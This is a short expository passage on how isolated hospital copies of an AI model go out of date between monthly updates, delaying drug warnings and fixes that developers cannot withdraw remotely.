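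Isolated copies also go out of date. If a hospital updates its model and medical references once a month, a drug warning issued the day after an update will be missing from the model's answers for four weeks unless staff add it by hand. A date beside each reference would at least show the doctor how old the advice is. Corrections to the model are delayed just as long, and a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can't withdraw the copy remotely, so somebody has to go to the machine and replace it.
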